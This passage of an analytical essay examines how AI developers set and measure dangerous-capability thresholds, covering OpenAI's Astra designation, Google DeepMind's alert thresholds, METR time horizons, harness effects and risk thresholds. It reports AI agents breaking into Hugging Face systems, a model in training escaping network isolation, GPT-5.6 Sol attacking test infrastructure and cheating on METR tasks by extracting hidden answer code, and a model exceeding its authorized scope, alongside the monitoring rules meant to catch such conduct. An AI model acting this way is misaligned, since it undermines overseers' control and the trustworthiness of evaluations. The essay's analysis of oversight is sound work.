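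It is harder to tell how much the threshold contributed to the later delay. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

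The threshold did lead directly to one measure. OpenAI now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Once it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so the extension was a substantial expense.

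OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it compromised a well-protected browser and an operating system.

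The expert assessments come closest to what the definition describes, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough, and it chose the more cautious reading. OpenAI had never named an ExploitBench score that would count as Critical, so the model's perfect score could not determine the answer.

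| Date | Model and level | Published evidence | Published pass mark | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, treated as High in biology | High not ruled out | None | Released with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High in cyber | High not ruled out | None | Released with stronger safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, Critical in cyber not ruled out | Internal tests and expert assessments, no scores | None | Some work paused, more monitoring |
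| 1 September 2026 | Astra, designated Critical in cyber | Test scores and expert assessments | None | Advanced cyber abilities restricted |

AFP reported that the release began on 3 September. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to trick the model, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would need to block the requests Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve.

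Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. Some work on Astra continued after 7 August under stricter controls, but OpenAI had then said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It later announced the Critical designation and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient in the same post. OpenAI therefore never publicly said it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

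In OpenAI's defence, it acted on the possibility three and a half weeks before it reached a conclusion, and its monitoring and security changes were costly. But it described the safeguards in blog posts, without pointing to a revised framework or a general standard for Critical models. Outsiders therefore had no such standard to check the safeguards against.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong critique, had raised concerns in 2025 about how quickly models would go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's designations were about seven months apart. At that speed, a company that begins designing its Critical safeguards when a model reaches High has little time to finish them.

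### What the Hugging Face breach tested

Astra was not involved in the July breach, and when it happened OpenAI had not rated any model above High, which is below its top level. The breach fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so it does not show that the thresholds failed at their main purpose.

The breach does show a gap in what the levels required. The framework's High safeguards mostly apply to models that OpenAI releases or uses widely inside the company, whereas the breach happened during a test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. But a refusal could hide what a model can do, so the framework calls for testing versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, which can require removing some of the protection against the ability being measured.

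OpenAI had partly foreseen this. It warned in the framework's entry on High cyber ability that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's control over every other risk. Even so, OpenAI was not monitoring all the training and test runs in which models used tools.

After the breach, OpenAI simulated the same kind of test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the more capable model. OpenAI designed both the test and Astra's training with the breach in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere. Still, ranking the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order for this danger.

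### From thresholds to reviews at each stage

OpenAI has since required more evidence about how models behave, whether or not they have crossed a new level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls the proposal an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

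OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews can catch a dangerous model that falls just below a capability threshold. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access. Reviewers still have to decide, without a numeric threshold, whether the combined protections are sufficient.

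Two OpenAI decisions in September show the change. On the 20th, a model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Both decisions seem to have depended on what the models did and how well OpenAI could contain them, rather than on a new capability level.

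The new procedures include some numbers that an auditor could check. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Someone with access to the logs could verify whether staff followed this rule much more easily than whether a set of safeguards "sufficiently minimizes" the risk of a catastrophe.

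### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. Its critical capability levels describe abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. They cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, among other risks. A model reaches the first cyber level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm.

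Google DeepMind's critical levels, like OpenAI's levels, are descriptions rather than scores, so the company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below the critical level. The gap, like Anthropic's sixfold buffer, should cover the progress a model could make between tests.

Suppose a test score of 80 corresponds to the critical level. Models gain up to 5 points a month, Google tests every three months, and the score can be wrong by 5 points. The alert should then be no higher than 80 − (5 × 3) − 5, which is 60. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, Google has to lower the alert to 45 or test every six weeks. In practice, nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to the critical level, so the margin also has to allow for that uncertainty.

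In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the first cyber level without reaching the level itself. Google thought a later version might reach that level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

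OpenAI responded to similar uncertainty by treating the model as High and applying the safeguards at once. At Google DeepMind, an alert mainly leads to closer study and preparation. This approach is less disruptive if the model turns out to be harmless, but it depends on Google recognizing the critical level in time. If a model stays above the alert threshold for several versions, the alert becomes less informative because it no longer shows how close the model is to the critical level.

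Google announced its newest leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, Business Today reported. The restriction alone does not show that Argon had reached a critical capability level or an alert threshold, because companies also limit early access for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

### A shared focal point?

The three companies have borrowed from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. All three have thresholds for weapons and AI research, but they set them at different levels.

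| Company | Lower weapons threshold | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Replaces all its research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Help that lets people with low to medium resources cause severe harm | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or automates a research team's work |

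If AI systems tripled the speed of research progress, Anthropic's threshold would apply but OpenAI's speed test for Critical would not, and at Google DeepMind people could argue about whether the change was substantial. An employee could not use these thresholds to get all three companies to stop at the same point.

The three companies converged more in practice on biological risk. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, and Google DeepMind reported its weapons alert in August. Anthropic's decision may have made it easier for the other two to act, since they would not be the only ones imposing extra restrictions on customers. But the companies' models were improving at about the same time, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have made the same choices independently.

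On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on how to measure AI progress and what monitoring improvements they should make before crossing each threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests, and wants the first to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

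Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is a plausible focal point because it is a single number that developers already calculate. But OpenAI has not proposed a specific value as a threshold or said who would enforce one. Even with a threshold, companies would be tempted to cross it first, much as colluding sellers are tempted to undercut an agreed price.

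Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 500 on the usual logarithmic scale. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is e^(500/250), or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 200 longer tokens, its perplexity is e^(500/200), or about 12.2.

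Companies could avoid that problem by measuring the error per character on an agreed text. Outsiders would still need a way to check the results, because OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

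## Measuring capability and risk close to a threshold

Scoring choices can change the results of capability tests much more than tokenization changes perplexity. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published capability estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model had cheated.

### Three time horizons for one model

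METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate the human time for each task and fit a logistic curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 11.3 hours and b is 0.7, the model completes about 85 per cent of one-hour tasks and 37 per cent of 24-hour tasks.

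METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is 40 per cent, but only five results remain. The task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent therefore depends heavily on how the tester treats cheating.

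No law uses time horizons, but a rule might require stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| How METR treats cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As success | over 270 hours | None given | Above |

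Even using the lowest estimate, OpenAI could not show with 95 per cent confidence that Sol was below 24 hours, because the confidence interval extends to 40 hours. If the regulator had to prove that Sol was above 24 hours, it could not do so with the estimate that discards the cheating, because that estimate's interval starts at 13 hours. The result would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof and how the rule defined success.

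METR called none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. A very imprecise measurement matters less when other evidence puts the model far from the threshold. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

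### Longer tests and better human times

The test suite added to the uncertainty caused by cheating. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite, so a 24-hour threshold would have been outside the range it could measure well.

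Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but scoring them depends on the staff's opinion. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

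The same model can also get a different result when the tasks change. When METR (2026) introduced an earlier suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. A regulator that wrote a threshold for one suite would have to reconsider it when the suite was replaced.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put Sol's lowest estimate anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change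 the trend. METR's data are therefore better for judging how fast models are improving than for deciding whether a particular model has passed 24 hours.

The same proportional increase in task time can mean very different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger one. A threshold at 10 minutes would be especially sensitive to small measurement errors.

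Even a precise score on these tasks might not show how useful a model is at work. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal company data to estimate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam acknowledges that some of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The comparison is a good reason not to read a 24-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three working days, but it doesn't provide a better number to put in a law.

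### Two scores on the same day

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

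The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
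| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A threshold of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have put Astra below the line with every Standard setting and above it with every Provider Adapter setting. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, but the same problem could arise in a test of hacking or biology.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. For a safety threshold, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever set-up works best. But if each company can choose its own harness, outsiders may be comparing results from different tests. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores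 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported much higher scores for its models when it enabled similar features.

A regulator can specify the harness in advance, but someone may later find a better one, so test results are stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute regards such results as a minimum measure of what a model can do. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network, but they don't show whether the model could break into harder ones.

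### A laboratory trial with novices

Weapons thresholds usually concern what a person can do with a model's help, so the most direct evidence comes from trials with people. Hong and colleagues published one such trial in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled viral reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The researchers fixed their main analysis in advance and did not know who was in which group.

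The main result was null, with 5.2 per cent of participants with language models completing the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. About nine people completed it in total, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

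Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the likelihood of success by about a quarter or increased it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubled novices' chance of success. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the uplift was above two and a 15 per cent chance that the models did not help at all. A regulator therefore could not prove a doubling, and a developer could not rule one out with 95 per cent confidence. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is similarly inconclusive for the company's twofold test. The Indian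 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

A larger trial would narrow the interval, whose width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. Bringing the top of the interval down to 2 would take about 480 people if the estimate stayed at 1.4, and about 5,500 if it were 1.8. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025, and companies had released more capable models by the time the results came out.

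### Safety margins

A regulator can allow for measurement error by setting the trigger a safety margin below the level considered dangerous, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. A lower trigger means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms.

Suppose that models become dangerous at a true score of 80 and that test scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 10. A regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, with a true score of 85, and 90 are harmless, with a true score of 65.

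| Trigger | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm for a harmless one | Expected misses | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31% | 7% | 3.1 | 6 |
| 70 | 7% | 31% | 0.7 | 28 |
| 60 | 0.6% | 69% | 0.1 | 62 |

Lowering the trigger from 80 to 70 prevents 2.4 misses but adds 22 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 60 is worthwhile only if a miss is about 57 times as bad, which is more plausible when a false alarm leads only to extra monitoring.

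A more precise test can reduce both kinds of error. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard deviation to 5, and a trigger at 75 would miss 2.3 per cent of dangerous models and catch 2.3 per cent of harmless ones. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects every test in the same way, such as a harness that prevents the model from using its full abilities. A margin for that kind of error has to be based on a judgement of how wrong the test could be.

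The regulator also has to control which results count. With the trigger at 80, a dangerous model scores below it 31 per cent of the time. A developer that ran three independent tests and reported only the lowest score would escape the rule 67 per cent of the time, without changing the model or falsifying anything.

### Thresholds stated as risk

A regulator could instead set a limit on risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than 10^-9 per hour, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have one such accident per century on average.

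Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Under such a threshold, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler and her colleagues consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it directly states how much danger is acceptable. It also accounts for safeguards, whereas a capability threshold treats a closely guarded model and an openly available one alike.

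The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines gave a method for calculating risk. Even the probability can be ambiguous. A one-in-100-million chance of serious harm seems negligible for a single conversation, but a service with a billion conversations a year would average ten such incidents annually.

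Probability and severity can also be combined in different ways. A 10 per cent chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give an expected loss of one life, so multiplication treats them as equal. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act implies a method that starts with severity, which would give priority to the possible catastrophe. They warn that companies allowed to choose the method may engage in "risk hacking" to get their systems into a lower category.

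The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models leaves much of this choice to the companies that sign it. For each systemic risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may also include estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave in the tiers. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The Code lets companies estimate risk in words as well as numbers and sets no common probability or level of harm, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

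### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose that an authority, not the company, should choose the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then use statistical tests to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. This separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical question of whether a system meets the limit.

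A method called RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in the most plausible wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these figures and uses it to estimate how often the system would make a serious mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and calculates how far this average could be from the true average. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

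Very low failure rates are still hard to certify. The formula behind gRoMA's error bound requires about 18,400 random inputs to estimate a rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, and about 184 million to estimate it to within a hundredth of a point. RoMA needs fewer samples for each input because it extrapolates from the fitted curve, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution, for example when language models deal with typing errors.

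Aviation engineers cannot verify a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing either. If n hours of testing produce no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so confirming the aviation limit would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of components. If three independent computers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. For software, engineers rely on a strict and fully documented development process. AI developers have no comparable list of components with known failure rates for a language model.

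The larger difficulty is that people attempting catastrophic misuse search for weaknesses. If one phrasing in 10,000 defeats a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 1,000 random phrasings has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate, which makes it better suited to certifying automatic braking in cars than safeguards against bioweapons development.

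### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are currently too unreliable to be the basis for most decisions. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and the estimates depend on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how attackers would respond to safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

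Suppose an authority will accept an added risk of one biological catastrophe per 10,000 years. It estimates that 10 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The existing risk is therefore also one in 10,000 a year. A model that multiplies each attacker's chance of success by u adds (u − 1)/10,000 to the annual risk, so the authority should set its capability threshold at a twofold uplift. If safeguards prevented 90 per cent of the attackers from getting help, the authority could tolerate an elevenfold uplift.

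If there were 100 attackers instead of 10, the threshold without safeguards would fall from a 2x uplift to 1.1x. With one attacker, it would rise to 11x. The calculation is too sensitive to its inputs for a court to use in deciding whether a company has broken the law. It is still useful for setting a capability threshold, because people who disagree about the 2x figure can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their chance of success or the acceptable risk.

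Koessler and her co-authors argue that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears most of it. Security and biology experts should estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success. If an AI company makes those estimates itself, it can raise its own capability threshold by assuming fewer attackers, and that assumption is harder to check than a test score.
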